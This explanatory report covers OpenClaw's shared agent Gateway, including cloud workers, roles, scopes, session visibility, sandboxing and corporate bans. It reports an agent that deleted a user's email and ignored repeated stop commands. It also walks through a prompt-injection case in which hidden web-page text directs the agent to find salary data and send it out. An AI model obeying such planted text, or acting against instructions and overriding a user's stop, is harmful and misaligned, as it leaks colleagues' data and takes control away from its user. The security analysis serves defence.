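Chen doesn't need access to the rented machine to join Ana's session. The worker sends its output to the Gateway as it runs, and the Gateway passes it on to every browser that has the session open. Chen can sign in from home and see the same tool calls as Ana. If the sharing settings let him write, his messages go through the Gateway to the worker. He can also look through the agent's current files, because the Gateway fetches them over its existing connection to the machine.

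The Gateway holds the transcript, so the team can change machines without starting a new conversation. If Ana stops the worker in the evening, Chen can write in the session the next morning and continue on a new machine, with the same transcript and the reconciled files.

The team can also choose "Move session…" to send the work to Chen's Mac or back to the Gateway. The Gateway interrupts any running turn, reconciles the files and deletes the old rented machine before it starts work in the new place. It does not repeat the interrupted turn, so somebody has to send that request again.

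The Gateway has to stay on throughout, even though the heavy work happens elsewhere. If the Gateway restarts during a model call, the call fails, according to OpenClaw. If the worker only loses its connection briefly, it can reconnect and resume the call.

### Messages wait until the turn ends

In the earlier example, Ben saved his refund code by steering. He can't do this in a worker-turn session, because OpenClaw can't pass a new message into a worker's running turn. His message, "Leave the refund code alone", would wait in the queue until the agent had finished, and by then the agent might have rewritten the code. Ben would do better to stop the turn, if he is allowed to, and then send his instruction.

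This limitation is awkward because the project recommends cloud workers for long jobs, the jobs a colleague is most likely to want to correct halfway through. Codex probably avoids this problem in remote-exec mode, because its loop stays on the Gateway.

A message may also wait a little longer while the Gateway reconciles the files. According to the early documentation, a new turn waited up to 15 seconds and failed if the Gateway was still busy. The later documentation says that the Gateway keeps the message and starts the turn automatically, and that people should not resend it.

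### When a machine fails

Suppose Chen's Mac loses its network connection while the agent is working there. The Control UI shows "Device offline", and the session waits until the Mac reconnects. The files stay where they are, so the team may lose only time, but any Codex attempt under way ends and has to start again.

If Ana can't wait, she can choose "Continue on Gateway…", which resumes from the last reconciled files. She may then lose the unfinished turn and whatever the agent has changed on the Mac since those files came back. According to OpenClaw, the Gateway cuts off the old worker's access to the session but can't confirm that the work on the Mac has stopped. A database update, for example, could keep running after the session moves. If nobody intervenes, the Gateway treats the Mac's working environment as gone after 14 days offline, though the Mac remains paired.

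A worker can also fail before it starts the turn. Once its process launches, it has 120 seconds to connect to the Gateway and start the turn. If it misses that deadline, the Gateway can try again with a new worker, up to five attempts in total, pausing longer before each one. Ana might therefore wait a little over ten minutes before the turn fails, or less if the turn's own time limit runs out first.

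She loses time but no work, because the Gateway retries only if the turn hasn't started. It stops immediately if it rejects the worker's credentials or build. OpenClaw gives these figures for paired devices, but they probably apply to cloud workers too, since those connect in much the same way. Renting and preparing the cloud machine takes additional minutes.

The team can lose much more if a rented machine disappears in the middle of a turn, which can happen without any fault in OpenClaw. By default, Crabbox first requests Spot machines from AWS and Azure, according to Crabbox's *Capacity And Fallback*. These are cheaper because the provider can take them back at short notice.

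If the machine is lost two hours into a turn, after the agent has edited 30 files, most of the transcript survives because the worker saves each complete message and tool result to the Gateway as it goes. A half-written reply may be lost. The edits are at greater risk because the Gateway normally brings files back only when a turn ends. The edits to all 30 files may have existed only on the lost machine, and Ana can recover only what the agent had already pushed to GitHub.

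The next turn starts from the last reconciled files, but the model receives a transcript that describes two hours of lost edits. Unless it checks the files, it may continue as if those edits were still there. Ana should ask it to compare the files with the transcript first. She could also have reduced the loss by splitting the job into shorter requests, since each completed turn brings its files back, or by asking the agent to push its work to GitHub as it went.

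In late August, OpenClaw called changes made since the last reconciliation "the only loss window". That is accurate for the project's files, but the window can last hours during a long turn.

The same kind of loss can happen when a lease ends. Under the suggested four-hour limit, a six-hour test run that Ana leaves overnight will not finish, and ordinary activity doesn't extend the limit. An administrator can set a longer limit, up to 24 hours where Crabbox's policy allows it.

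If the Gateway itself restarts, it keeps the rented machine and recovers any results that were waiting for reconciliation. It ends the interrupted turn and does not automatically repeat a command that was running. Ana has to work out how far the command got, but not repeating it avoids charging a customer twice or applying the same database change again.

### Paying less for idle machines

A rented machine costs money between turns as well as during them. Since version 2.0, an administrator can have the Gateway suspend a worker once its session has been idle for a set time. The shortest setting is one minute, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*. The Gateway reconciles the files and releases the machine, and a replacement is rented automatically when the next message arrives. The Gateway doesn't suspend a worker that has a turn running, messages waiting or files still to reconcile.

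Suspending an idle machine can save a lot of money. Crabbox's *Cost And Usage* gives $3.00 an hour as the fallback rate for estimating the cost of an AWS machine when Crabbox has no better price. At that rate, if a machine on a 24-hour lease sits idle for 15 hours overnight, the idle time costs $45. If the machine suspends after 45 minutes, the idle time costs $2.25, plus storage for any saved image. The real price may be quite different, and the fallback rate for other providers is only $0.50 an hour.

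Crabbox can also block a machine rental that would take a team over its monthly budget. This works only if the team uses Crabbox's shared coordinator service and someone has set a budget, because there is none by default.

After a suspension, the replacement machine has to go through setup again, but warm images make this faster. These are snapshots of a machine that already has the necessary tools and OpenClaw's software installed, and usually the project's committed code as well. In OpenClaw's test of 26 August, starting from an image cut the wait in a local container from 101 seconds to 40. The test produced no image on AWS because Crabbox required an administrator's token, so there is no warm time to compare with the 221 and 311 seconds. One pair of times from a local container is weak evidence of how much time a team on AWS would save.

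The developers also considered keeping stopped machines with their disks intact. They decided against it partly because Hetzner charges full price for a stopped server, and a stopped AWS machine costs about as much as a snapshot. They estimated that snapshot storage costs roughly €0.01 to €0.05 per gigabyte per month, so a 20-gigabyte image would cost between €0.20 and €1 a month.

By December, OpenClaw was making these images by default on Linux when it knew the class of machine. They are due for a refresh after 24 hours and expire after 14 days without use, according to OpenClaw's *Cloud worker warm images*. The images contain the project's code and whatever the setup left in the machine's caches, so the page advises sharing them only between mutually trusted workloads.

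The December documentation also describes ready workers, machines that OpenClaw starts in advance and keeps running for the next session. The default is one for each combination of repository and profile, with at most four per Gateway. A ready worker saves the wait for a new machine, but the team pays for it while it sits idle. That may be worthwhile for a team that opens cloud sessions all day, but it would make little difference to Ana, who starts one session and then waits 40 minutes for her tests.

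## What may each person do, and whose accounts does the agent use?

Ana could rent a cloud machine because she is an administrator. Ben writes code for the shop and doesn't need to change the Gateway's settings. Dana, a contractor working for a month on the checkout page, needs even less access. OpenClaw can give the three different permissions only if it can identify which of them is using the browser.

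### How the Gateway identifies people

OpenClaw's *Team setup* describes three ways to let colleagues reach the Gateway from their own computers: Tailscale, a trusted proxy, and a shared token or password.

Tailscale, the recommended option, is a private network that people join with their own login. When Ben opens the Control UI over it, his request carries that login. The Gateway confirms the login with Tailscale before letting him in, so the team doesn't have to hand out a password.

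A trusted proxy, such as Cloudflare Access, is a server that sits in front of the Gateway and handles sign-in. When Ben goes to the Gateway's web address and signs in with his company account, the proxy forwards his request with his email address attached. The Gateway checks that the request came from a proxy on its list, then uses the email address to look up Ben's profile, which holds his name, picture and role. If he later signs in with a different email address, the Gateway won't recognise him as Ben unless an administrator has linked the two.

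Cloudflare attaches a signed statement to each request, but according to OpenClaw's *Cloudflare Tunnel and Access*, the Gateway checks only that the statement is present and does not verify the signature. A program running on the Gateway's own machine could therefore try to pass as Ana by sending her email address. OpenClaw advises closing the port to everything except the proxy and running only trusted software on that machine. In documentation from before version 2.0, OpenClaw explained that its security audit deliberately gives every trusted-proxy setup a critical warning, as a reminder of how much depends on the proxy.

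A shared password proves only that the sender knows it, which is why everyone who uses one gets the same owner profile.

A Gateway can accept Tailscale logins and a password at the same time, and the password keeps working as before when a team sets up roles. If Dana knows the office password, she could presumably sign in as the owner and avoid her role's limits. The team should change the password when it gives people their own sign-ins.

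### The scopes

After a person signs in, scopes determine what their connection may do. OpenClaw had six scopes before version 2.0 and later had eight, which is the number in its *Identity and roles*. As of December 2026, OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists two more, which cover only sessions.

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read | Seeing sessions, logs and status across the Gateway |
| Write | Everything in read, plus sending messages, using tools and passing commands to paired devices |
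| Admin | Everything, including changing settings and installing updates |
| Pairing | Approving and removing devices |
| Approvals | Deciding on commands and plugin actions that need permission |
| Questions | Answering questions the agent has put to people |
| Talk | Starting and steering voice conversations |
| Talk secrets | Reading the voice settings, including secret keys |
| Session read (added later) | Reading visible sessions, without the rest of read |
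| Session write (added later) | Session read, plus starting and continuing one's own sessions |

The Gateway works out the required scope from the content of each request. Ben needs the write scope to send the agent an ordinary message, but the admin scope to send a chat command that changes the configuration. The Gateway refuses any kind of request to which OpenClaw's developers have not assigned a scope.

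### Named roles

Scopes don't distinguish between Ben's sessions and Ana's, or between one agent and another. Named roles do, and documentation from around the release of version 2.0 already described them. An administrator defines a role such as "maintainer" or "guest" with these settings:

- Other people's sessions: whether the person can't see them, can only read them, can suggest messages or can take part.
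- Agents: which agents the person may use, either all of them or a list.
- Scopes: the most the person may ever hold.
- Sandbox: whether the person's new sessions must run in one.

If a role hides other people's sessions, the Gateway also hides its total model costs from people with that role, since the total could include work in those sessions. The list of agents controls which agents Dana can use, but if her role lets her read other people's sessions, she can read shared ones no matter which agent they used.

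A role can also limit which models a person uses. As of December, Codex generally refuses requests from people whose role has such a limit, because OpenClaw can't yet confirm that Codex follows the limit exactly.

Around the time of version 2.0, OpenClaw's example guest role had the ordinary read and write scopes. The current team guide corrects this by giving guests only the session write scope, because the ordinary scopes also cover logs, messages to chat apps and control of paired devices. A team that copied the first example should narrow its guest role.

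### The connection and the role must both allow it

A person has a scope only if their connection grants it and their role allows it, so a role can remove scopes but not add them.

To set the connection's scopes, the Gateway combines any that an administrator has approved for Ben's browser with any that the configuration grants to his login. A trusted proxy can then limit these scopes, and finally the Gateway removes any that Ben's role does not allow.

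| | Ana, administrator | Ben, developer | Dana, contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection grants | Admin | Read, write | Read, write |
| Role allows | Admin | Read, write, approvals | Session read, session write |
| Scopes in effect | Admin, which includes all the others | Read, write | Session read, session write |
| Other people's sessions | Full access, including Drafts | Can take part | Can only read |
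| Sandbox for new sessions | Depends on the agent's settings | Depends on the agent's settings | Always |

Ben's role would let him approve commands, but his connection doesn't grant the approvals scope. Until Ana adds that scope to his connection, he has to wait for her when a command needs permission.

Dana's connection grants the write scope, which includes both session scopes, so the Gateway keeps those two and removes the rest. She can start, continue and stop her own sessions, but she can't read the Gateway's logs or send messages through the shop's chat accounts.

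Ana could easily lock herself out of her settings. OpenClaw's example configuration defines only two roles, maintainer and guest, and neither allows admin access. If she made herself a maintainer, she would lose admin access and keep only read, write and approvals. If she forgot to assign herself a role, she would get the default, which is guest in the example. She therefore needs a role that explicitly includes admin. She can assign everyone's role by GitHub login in the configuration before they first sign in.

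If the team configures no roles, only the connection's scopes and each session's sharing settings apply. Dana would keep ordinary read and write access, no list would limit her to certain agents, and nothing would force her sessions into a sandbox. That is reasonable for three colleagues, but it gives a contractor more access than she needs. Once a team configures roles, it must choose a default for people without an assigned role. For a hardened installation, OpenClaw recommends a default that denies everything, so that someone the proxy admits by mistake can do nothing.

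### Inviting someone into a session

Ana can invite someone into the payment session by mentioning them if she created the session or is an administrator, and if that person's role permits such invitations. The Gateway grants access when it saves her message. If the notification then fails, the person keeps access, and OpenClaw warns Ana that they may not have been notified.

An invitation doesn't add scopes, so it would help Dana little in her present role. With only the session scopes, she can read other people's sessions but not write in them, even when they are Shared. Her role also requires a sandbox, so she can't start work in a session that runs directly on the Gateway's machine. Dana could help with the payment bug only if Ana first moved her to a broader role with the ordinary write scope and no sandbox requirement.

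Ana can also invite someone who has never used the Gateway, if the team uses OpenClaw ID accounts and her browser holds the owner key. She enters the person's email address and gets a link to send them. The Gateway creates a placeholder profile, so she can mention the newcomer and give them access to the session before they join. Nobody can sign in as the placeholder. When the newcomer uses the link and Ana approves the request, their account takes over the profile and they can see the mention.

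### Removing someone while the agent is working

Suppose Dana has the broader role and has asked the agent in Ana's session to rewrite the checkout tests. If Ana withdraws Dana's access when the agent is halfway through, the way Ana does it determines what happens to the task.

| Ana's action | Effect on Dana's running task |
|---|---|
| Changes the session to Draft | It continues |
| Removes Dana from the session, or lets her only read it | It stops, unless Dana's device can still send messages there |
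| Gives Dana a lower role | It stops, along with her work in every other session |
| Edits the definition of Dana's role | It continues, and the new rules apply from her next message |

When the Gateway stops a task, it keeps the text written so far and ends any commands and child sessions the task had started. A notice in the session shows Dana's name and why the task was stopped. Her file edits remain, so somebody still has to check the half-rewritten tests. Dana can't rejoin by resending an old message, but Ana can invite her again with a new mention.

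Editing the role is the easiest of these to get wrong. If Ana removes write from the contractor role, tasks that began earlier still run to the end, but she might assume that all contractors' work has stopped. OpenClaw documents an exception for models. If she bars the role from using a model, the Gateway immediately cancels requests to that model.

If Ben had started a Codex task and Dana had steered it by adding an instruction, her instruction may in some circumstances continue under Ben's authority after she loses access. Ben would then need to stop the task himself.

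When Dana's month is over, Ana should remove her from Cloudflare and also change her role on the Gateway. An open chat connection can outlast a Cloudflare sign-in, so removing Dana from Cloudflare may not end a session she already has open. Assigning her a new role disconnects her immediately.

### Personal model accounts

When version 2.0 was released, the team guide did not mention personal model accounts. In September, v2026.9.2 let people who share a Gateway connect their own. OpenAI users can sign in with ChatGPT or enter an API key, which a provider issues for software access and normally bills by usage. OpenClaw accepts only an API key for Anthropic, so a colleague can't connect a Claude subscription this way.

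Ana connects her OpenAI account and makes it her default for new chats. When she starts the payment session, the Gateway attaches that account to the session, and it stays attached no matter who writes next. If Ben steers the agent, the model calls go through Ana's account. They still do after Chen becomes the owner, even if he forks the session to try another approach. If Ana later picks a different default, the payment session keeps the old account.

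Some costs can be charged to an account other than Ana's. If her account fails, perhaps because it has reached a spending limit, OpenClaw can switch to a shared account the team has set up with the same provider. If the agent starts a child session, for instance to search the error logs, the child session does not inherit Ana's account and probably uses the Gateway's shared account instead.

Suppose Ana's account charges by use, and the model calls in her session cost $2 for her own requests, $1 for Ben's and $9 for Chen's. A child session costs another $3. Ana pays the $12 for her session, and the team pays the $3 for the child session. If her account fails after $8, the shared account covers the remaining $4, so Ana pays $8 and the team pays $7. Chen pays nothing in either case, although his requests caused most of the cost.

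The Control UI wouldn't make this clear to any of them. It labels the session with the account someone selected, but OpenClaw warns that the label doesn't prove which account was billed. Ana would have to check her OpenAI bill.

Chen can avoid the problem by selecting his own account in the session's model menu before he continues. He can't select Ana's account for a session of his own, because each person may choose only from the accounts they have saved. If Ana clears her default account, the change affects only new chats. To be sure that existing sessions stop using her account, she has to revoke the credential with OpenAI.

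The team still pays the rent for any cloud machine, whichever model account the session uses.

### The agent's own authority

The limits described so far apply to what people may ask of the Gateway. The agent has its own tools and credentials, and anyone allowed to direct it can use them through it. OpenClaw's documentation says that such a person "can make it do anything that agent can do".

For example, Dana has no account on the shop's GitHub repository. She can still have the agent change the checkout code in one of her own sessions, then publish the change as a draft pull request through the team's shared GitHub account. OpenClaw never merges the pull request, but it can't stop somebody from merging it on GitHub. The guide therefore recommends using GitHub's branch rules to prevent the shared account from merging changes or skipping review.

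The limits on the agent apply separately from those on the person. Ana's admin scope doesn't let her use a tool that the agent's policy forbids, according to OpenClaw, though as an administrator she could change the policy. Ben's write scope is enough to call most of the agent's tools directly, but the tools that manage scheduled jobs, the Gateway and paired devices require admin scope.

A role's list of permitted agents is therefore one of the more useful ways to limit a contractor's access. Ana could create a second agent with access to the checkout code but not the shop's email or customer records, and allow Dana to use only that one. If Ana instead gave Dana a narrower scope on the main agent, Dana would still be directing an agent that can read the mailbox.

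People can also reach the agent through a chat app, without signing in to the Control UI. By default, the agent responds in a group only if an administrator has allowed that group and somebody mentions the agent. Also by default, a person who messages the agent privately for the first time gets a pairing code that someone has to approve. But a person's role applies in a chat app only if an administrator has linked their chat account to their Gateway profile. If Dana is in the team's Slack channel and nobody has linked her account, her role probably won't limit what she can ask the agent to do there.

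## Does sharing keep one person's data safe from another?

A shared agent does not reliably keep one person's data safe from another. Roles and scopes control what people can do through their own connections, but the agent can often reach much more than any one of them should see. OpenClaw intends each Gateway for people who trust each other and recommends separate Gateways for people who don't.

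### One Gateway, one trust boundary

A system treats everyone inside its trust boundary as trustworthy. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* places this boundary around a whole Gateway because everyone who uses an agent shares its authority.

In May 2026, OpenClaw's guidance still assumed one user per Gateway. OpenClaw now also supports teams whose members trust each other, but it still rules out use by people who might attack one another. Named roles didn't change this. The trust model describes them as guardrails for collaboration.

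A tenant is a customer, team or organisation whose data a shared system has to keep apart from everyone else's. Two competing shops that rent space on the same web server are tenants, and neither has to trust the other. OpenClaw doesn't offer that kind of separation inside a Gateway.

liyouqi, in *Why I build a multi-user OpenClaw Gateway*, describes an attempt to add it. Several relatives wanted their own version of a blood-pressure assistant, so liyouqi gave each a tenant label, stored their data under it, and told the model to stay within the current tenant. This sometimes worked, but context kept crossing between users even after stricter prompts. liyouqi eventually gave each person a separate container with its own copy of OpenClaw, and recommends this for groups of five to 20. The post doesn't count the leaks or identify their exact cause, but OpenClaw has several features that could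 produce them.

### How the agent reaches other people's work

Suppose the shop now has five people: Ana, Ben and Chen, plus Eva, who does the accounts, and Finn, who does the marketing. All five use the same agent.

Each session has a key, which the Gateway uses to find the right transcript. The key determines where a message goes but doesn't prove that the sender is allowed to access the session. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*, an analysis from before version 2.0, warned that people who mistake the key for proof of permission end up using routing as access control.

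By default, all direct messages from chat apps to an agent go into one main session, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. If Eva and Finn each write to the agent privately on Telegram, they are adding to the same conversation, and the agent may repeat to Finn something Eva told it. UNU considered this the most direct risk of a shared installation. An administrator can give each sender a separate session, but the agent may still be able to look up the other sessions.

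An agent's session tools can list, read and search sessions and send messages to them. By default, an agent running without a sandbox can use these tools on every session on the Gateway, including those of other people and other agents. The documentation says only incognito sessions stay hidden, so the agent can probably access Ana's Drafts too. This access is also much of the appeal of a shared agent, since Steinberger praised his team's agent for knowing what everyone was working on.

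Sessions used to have narrower access to one another by default. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026), a February entry in a public database of software flaws, describes session tools that could expose one person's transcripts to another in less trusting teams. It rates the problem as medium severity. The fix restricted most sessions to accessing themselves and the sessions they had started. By September, the default covered all of an agent's sessions, and v2026.9.2 extended it to the whole Gateway. OpenClaw warned about the change at the top of the release notes, but a team that had never changed the settings and upgraded without reading the notes got the wider access.

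On its multi-user mode page, OpenClaw tells people who must not see each other's sessions to use separate agents or separate Gateways. But since September, separate agents haven't been enough on their own. If Ana created a second agent for Dana, the contractor, that agent could search the main agent's conversations unless Ana narrowed the settings or ran it in a sandbox, as Dana's role requires.

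The agent can also run commands on the Gateway's machine or a paired device, by default without anyone's approval. OpenClaw calls this default a deliberate convenience for a single trusted operator. Version 2.0 added a choice of read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session, and only administrators can choose full access. Sessions from before the upgrade keep their old permissions until someone changes them.

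### Settings that narrow the agent's reach

An administrator can choose how far the session tools reach. OpenClaw documents four settings.

| Setting | What the session tools can reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The current session | The agent's memory has its own search, which covers more than one session |
| Tree | The current session and those it started | The agent's main session can still reach all of that agent's sessions |
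| Agent | All sessions of the same agent | This includes other people's conversations with it |
| All (default) | Every session on the Gateway | Only incognito sessions stay hidden |

With "all", the administrator can also list which agents may reach each other's sessions. If the list is empty, every agent can reach every other agent's sessions. If Ana lists two agents and later deletes both, OpenClaw removes their names and leaves the list empty, so all the remaining agents can reach each other's sessions. She has to check the list whenever she deletes an agent.

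These settings restrict the session tools, not the agent's commands. Without a sandbox, commands on the Gateway's machine normally run under the Gateway's user account, so the agent could probably open the transcript database directly even with the setting at "self". The setting therefore needs a sandbox to withstand an attack.

The sandbox restricts the agent's file tools as well as its commands. By default it is a Docker container, which runs programs on the same computer but gives them their own view of its files and network. The Gateway runs outside the sandbox. Once an administrator turns the sandbox on, the container by default has no network connection and no access to the agent's usual working folder.

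However, each agent has one container by default. If Finn and Eva used the same agent, they would share a container and its files unless the administrator chose one container per session. The sandbox also limits only the session inside it, so an agent outside can still read that session's transcript. OpenClaw says the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", and administrators can weaken it by giving it access to other folders or letting some commands run outside it.

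### A salary file and a hostile web page

Eva keeps a spreadsheet of everyone's salary in a folder the agent can read, because the agent helps her prepare the payroll. The team hasn't changed the default settings.

Finn could ask the agent what Ben earns. The model might refuse, but nothing in OpenClaw would stop it from answering, because the agent is allowed to open the file and Finn is allowed to use the agent. Ben's salary could also leak without Finn asking for it. For example, Finn might ask the agent to summarise a competitor's web page that contains hidden text telling AI agents to find salary information and send it to an outside address.

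This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, message or file as an instruction. The text enters the conversation because Finn asked for the page. He has done nothing wrong, and nobody has broken into the Gateway.

OpenClaw puts markers around outside text to mark it as untrusted, and removes certain character sequences that some models could mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. The model may still follow the hidden instruction. It can then open Eva's spreadsheet or, if she has moved the file, search her old sessions for the figures. Requiring approval for commands wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent has a separate tool for reading files.

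The agent then needs a way to send the figures out. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, agents with the message tool can write to other conversations and other chat services by default. The agent could also send the data through a web request or a command. Finn may get a good summary of the page and never look at the tool calls above it.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are old, and newer ones may resist better. But the contest counted an attack only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, so an agent that openly emailed the salary file would not have counted. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least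 one success. The same page cites published success rates above 80% when human attackers adapt to leading defences.

The team can interrupt the attack at several points.

| For the attack to work | What would make this harder | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the hidden text | A strong model, and a separate agent that only reads web pages and passes on a summary | The summary may repeat the hidden instruction |
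| The agent finds the salaries | Moving the file out of reach, a sandbox, and session visibility set to "self" | The figures may be in the agent's memory or in the current session |
| The salaries leave the company | Limiting messages to the current conversation, turning off web tools where possible, and a sandbox without a network | The agent can still show the figures to Finn |

OpenClaw recommends the separate reading agent, but if that agent had the usual session tools and no sandbox, it could search Eva's transcripts itself or message the main agent and ask it to. Ana would need to remove those tools and restrict which agents can contact each other.

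For a team this small, it would be easier to keep the salary file away from any agent that browses the web. Eva could prepare the payroll with an agent on a second Gateway that only she and Ana use. Moving the file wouldn't remove the salary figures from the transcripts of old sessions, so those would still need attention.

### Are separate Gateways enough?

OpenClaw's case for its design has three steps:

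1. The people who share a Gateway trust each other, so the Gateway doesn't have to defend them against each other.
2. Checks inside OpenClaw can't reliably contain an agent that runs commands. Strong separation has to come from the operating system or from separate machines.
3. People who don't trust each other can therefore use separate Gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

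This works fairly well for a small start-up. Five people who know each other gain a lot from an agent that can see all their work, and a second Gateway for payroll is cheap. But trust between colleagues usually depends on the subject. Ben may trust Finn with the shop's source code but still want to keep his own salary private from him. Even if its staff trust each other, the start-up should therefore put on a shared Gateway only what everyone using it may see.

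A large firm with contractors can't assume that everyone trusts each other. Among hundreds of people, some will be careless, some will be about to leave, and one may have a stolen password. Separate Gateways protect teams from one another, but they make it harder to share sessions. An employee who brings a contractor into a session on the main Gateway also brings them inside its trust boundary. Someone also has to update and monitor every extra Gateway, though OpenClaw has since built tools for running many of them.

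The salary example is a harder case for OpenClaw's argument because the salaries can leak even though all five people are honest, as the first step requires. Eva's second Gateway helps because it keeps the payroll away from the agent that reads Finn's web pages. It would protect her much less if her own agent also browsed the web. Separate Gateways work well against untrustworthy colleagues, but a team also has to keep confidential data away from agents that read untrusted content.

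OpenClaw advises administrators to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. The defaults for shared Gateways don't fit that advice very well, because they give a manipulated agent access to every transcript.

### NanoClaw's objection

NanoClaw is a smaller open-source agent designed around containers. *NanoClaw Security Model* argues against relying on permission checks inside an application. NanoClaw instead puts each agent in a container where only selected folders are visible. If Finn's agent runs in a container without the salary file, no instruction on a web page can make it open that file, whereas a permission check would have to be right every time.

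NanoClaw has since strengthened this separation. In March, Docker (2026) announced that every NanoClaw agent could run in a disposable micro-VM, a small virtual machine that is usually harder to escape than a container. Docker makes the sandbox product used here, so its praise for the design is partly advertising.

OpenClaw's trust model supports most of NanoClaw's point, though it doesn't mention NanoClaw. It describes command approvals as guardrails and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts for strong boundaries. The technical reason it gives is that an approval covers a particular command and, where possible, the files it names, but a script can load other code that OpenClaw doesn't check. If Ana reads a script and approves it, the script could still run code she hasn't seen.

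The two projects therefore differ mainly in their defaults. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person who doesn't want to approve every command, so its sandbox is off by default, which is reasonable for a personal assistant. For a shared Gateway, I think NanoClaw's default is better, because a team that never changes the settings still gets some separation.

Containers alone would not stop the salary leak if Eva's agent could read both the file and the web. NanoClaw can block an agent's direct internet access, but leaves this off by default because it breaks some tools. OpenClaw's sandbox, once turned on, is stricter because its containers start without a network. Cutting off the network is easier for OpenClaw because it calls the model from outside the container, while NanoClaw runs the whole agent inside.

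Teams can also use the chipmaker NVIDIA's NemoClaw to run OpenClaw itself inside an outer sandbox with rules for files and network connections. According to NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope*, NemoClaw leaves security inside the application to OpenClaw. NemoClaw could block the hostile page's attempt to send data to an unknown address, but Finn could still ask the agent for Ben's salary.

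### What OpenClaw doesn't count as a vulnerability

If Finn reported the salary leak to OpenClaw as a security flaw, the project would probably close the report without a fix. Its trust model lists several kinds of report that it treats this way:

- Prompt injection that doesn't get past a permission rule, a sign-in check or a sandbox.
- An operator reading other people's chat history on a shared Gateway through the normal functions.
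- A session key that doesn't work as proof of identity.
- Agents reading each other's sessions under the default settings.
- Any attack that assumes hostile tenants on one Gateway.

OpenClaw's reason is that none of these breaks a protection it has promised. It does accept reports about protections that fail. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* describes a flaw that let a manipulated model change settings OpenClaw was supposed to protect. *CVE-2026-53844* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a memory search that bypassed the limits on which sessions a caller could see. Reading another session is a vulnerability if the agent gets around limits an administrator has set on session visibility, but normal behaviour if no one has set any.

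The rule is consistent and spares the developers many reports about intended behavior. But it makes the number of published vulnerabilities a poor guide to the risk of sharing an agent. The February advisory dealt with session tools that had too much access across users, and the default set in September gives those tools access across the whole Gateway. When several agents share a Gateway, OpenClaw's security audit marks that default as informational, and raises it to a warning only if it finds signs that the users may not all trust each other. Ana's audit could therefore show no serious warnings even if her agent would tell Finn what Ben earns.

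## Why did companies restrict OpenClaw, and how far does version 2.0 answer them?

Companies began keeping OpenClaw off work computers in February 2026, about six months before version 2.0. They worried mainly about what an agent could do with an employee's access. Meanwhile, security researchers were finding thousands of exposed installations, malware in OpenClaw's marketplace and serious flaws in the software. Version 2.0 at least partly addresses most of these problems, but several of the protections work only after an administrator turns them on.

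### Who restricted it

By 8 February, the South Korean search company Naver, messaging company Kakao and second-hand marketplace Danggeun had told their staff not to use OpenClaw at work. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) quotes a Kakao representative as saying that the company was restricting OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect its information assets. Kakao's wording seems to leave employees free to run OpenClaw at home on their own computers, although the article's headline calls the restriction a ban.

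The Korean companies judged that their existing security systems could not control an agent with access to internal systems, according to the news site Bizhankook. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* explains that an agent often works through its user's own accounts, so misuse can blend into normal activity. If a manipulated agent uses Ana's login to download the customer list, the company's logs may show only that Ana downloaded it.

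Meta also banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), a 16 February entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than Kakao's own statement.

CloudOne Digital, a smaller company, issued a *Company-Wide Security Alert* forbidding staff to install OpenClaw on any company laptop or server, because the agent can connect to email, change files, run commands and install extensions. The company mistakenly treated OpenClaw and Moltbook, a separate social network for AI agents, as two names for one tool, but its reasons describe OpenClaw correctly.

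In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, were warned not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some of these organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. At about the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw, according to CyberDesserts's *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

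### The agent that forgot to wait

The best-known accident happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, a field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on a small test inbox.

The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter summary so that the conversation fits into the model's input. Yue's instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting email. Willison (2026) republished Yue's account on 23 February, with a screenshot of the conversation. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it twice to stop and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued to run commands. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone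 and had to run to the Mac mini where the agent was working.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that they had deleted all such instructions they could find, but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

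The incident probably did not contribute to Meta's ban. One of the agent's commands refers to mail older than 15 February, so the deletions apparently happened around the time of the OECD's entry or later.

The important detail for a company is that Yue stated the condition in the conversation, so it worked only as long as the model received and followed it. The Gateway enforces its rules regardless of what is in the model's context. The agent was deleting mail through terminal commands, so a setting that required approval for each command would probably have stopped it at the first one.

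### Installations open to the internet

Many people made their Gateways reachable from the public internet, where anyone can find them and try to get in. Published counts of these installations range from about 21,000 to more than 500,000.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of visible installations grew from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, ending on 31 January. Most required a token before a visitor could see or do anything, but some gave strangers access. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, reports that a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages in late January, and lists access to stored credentials among the consequences.

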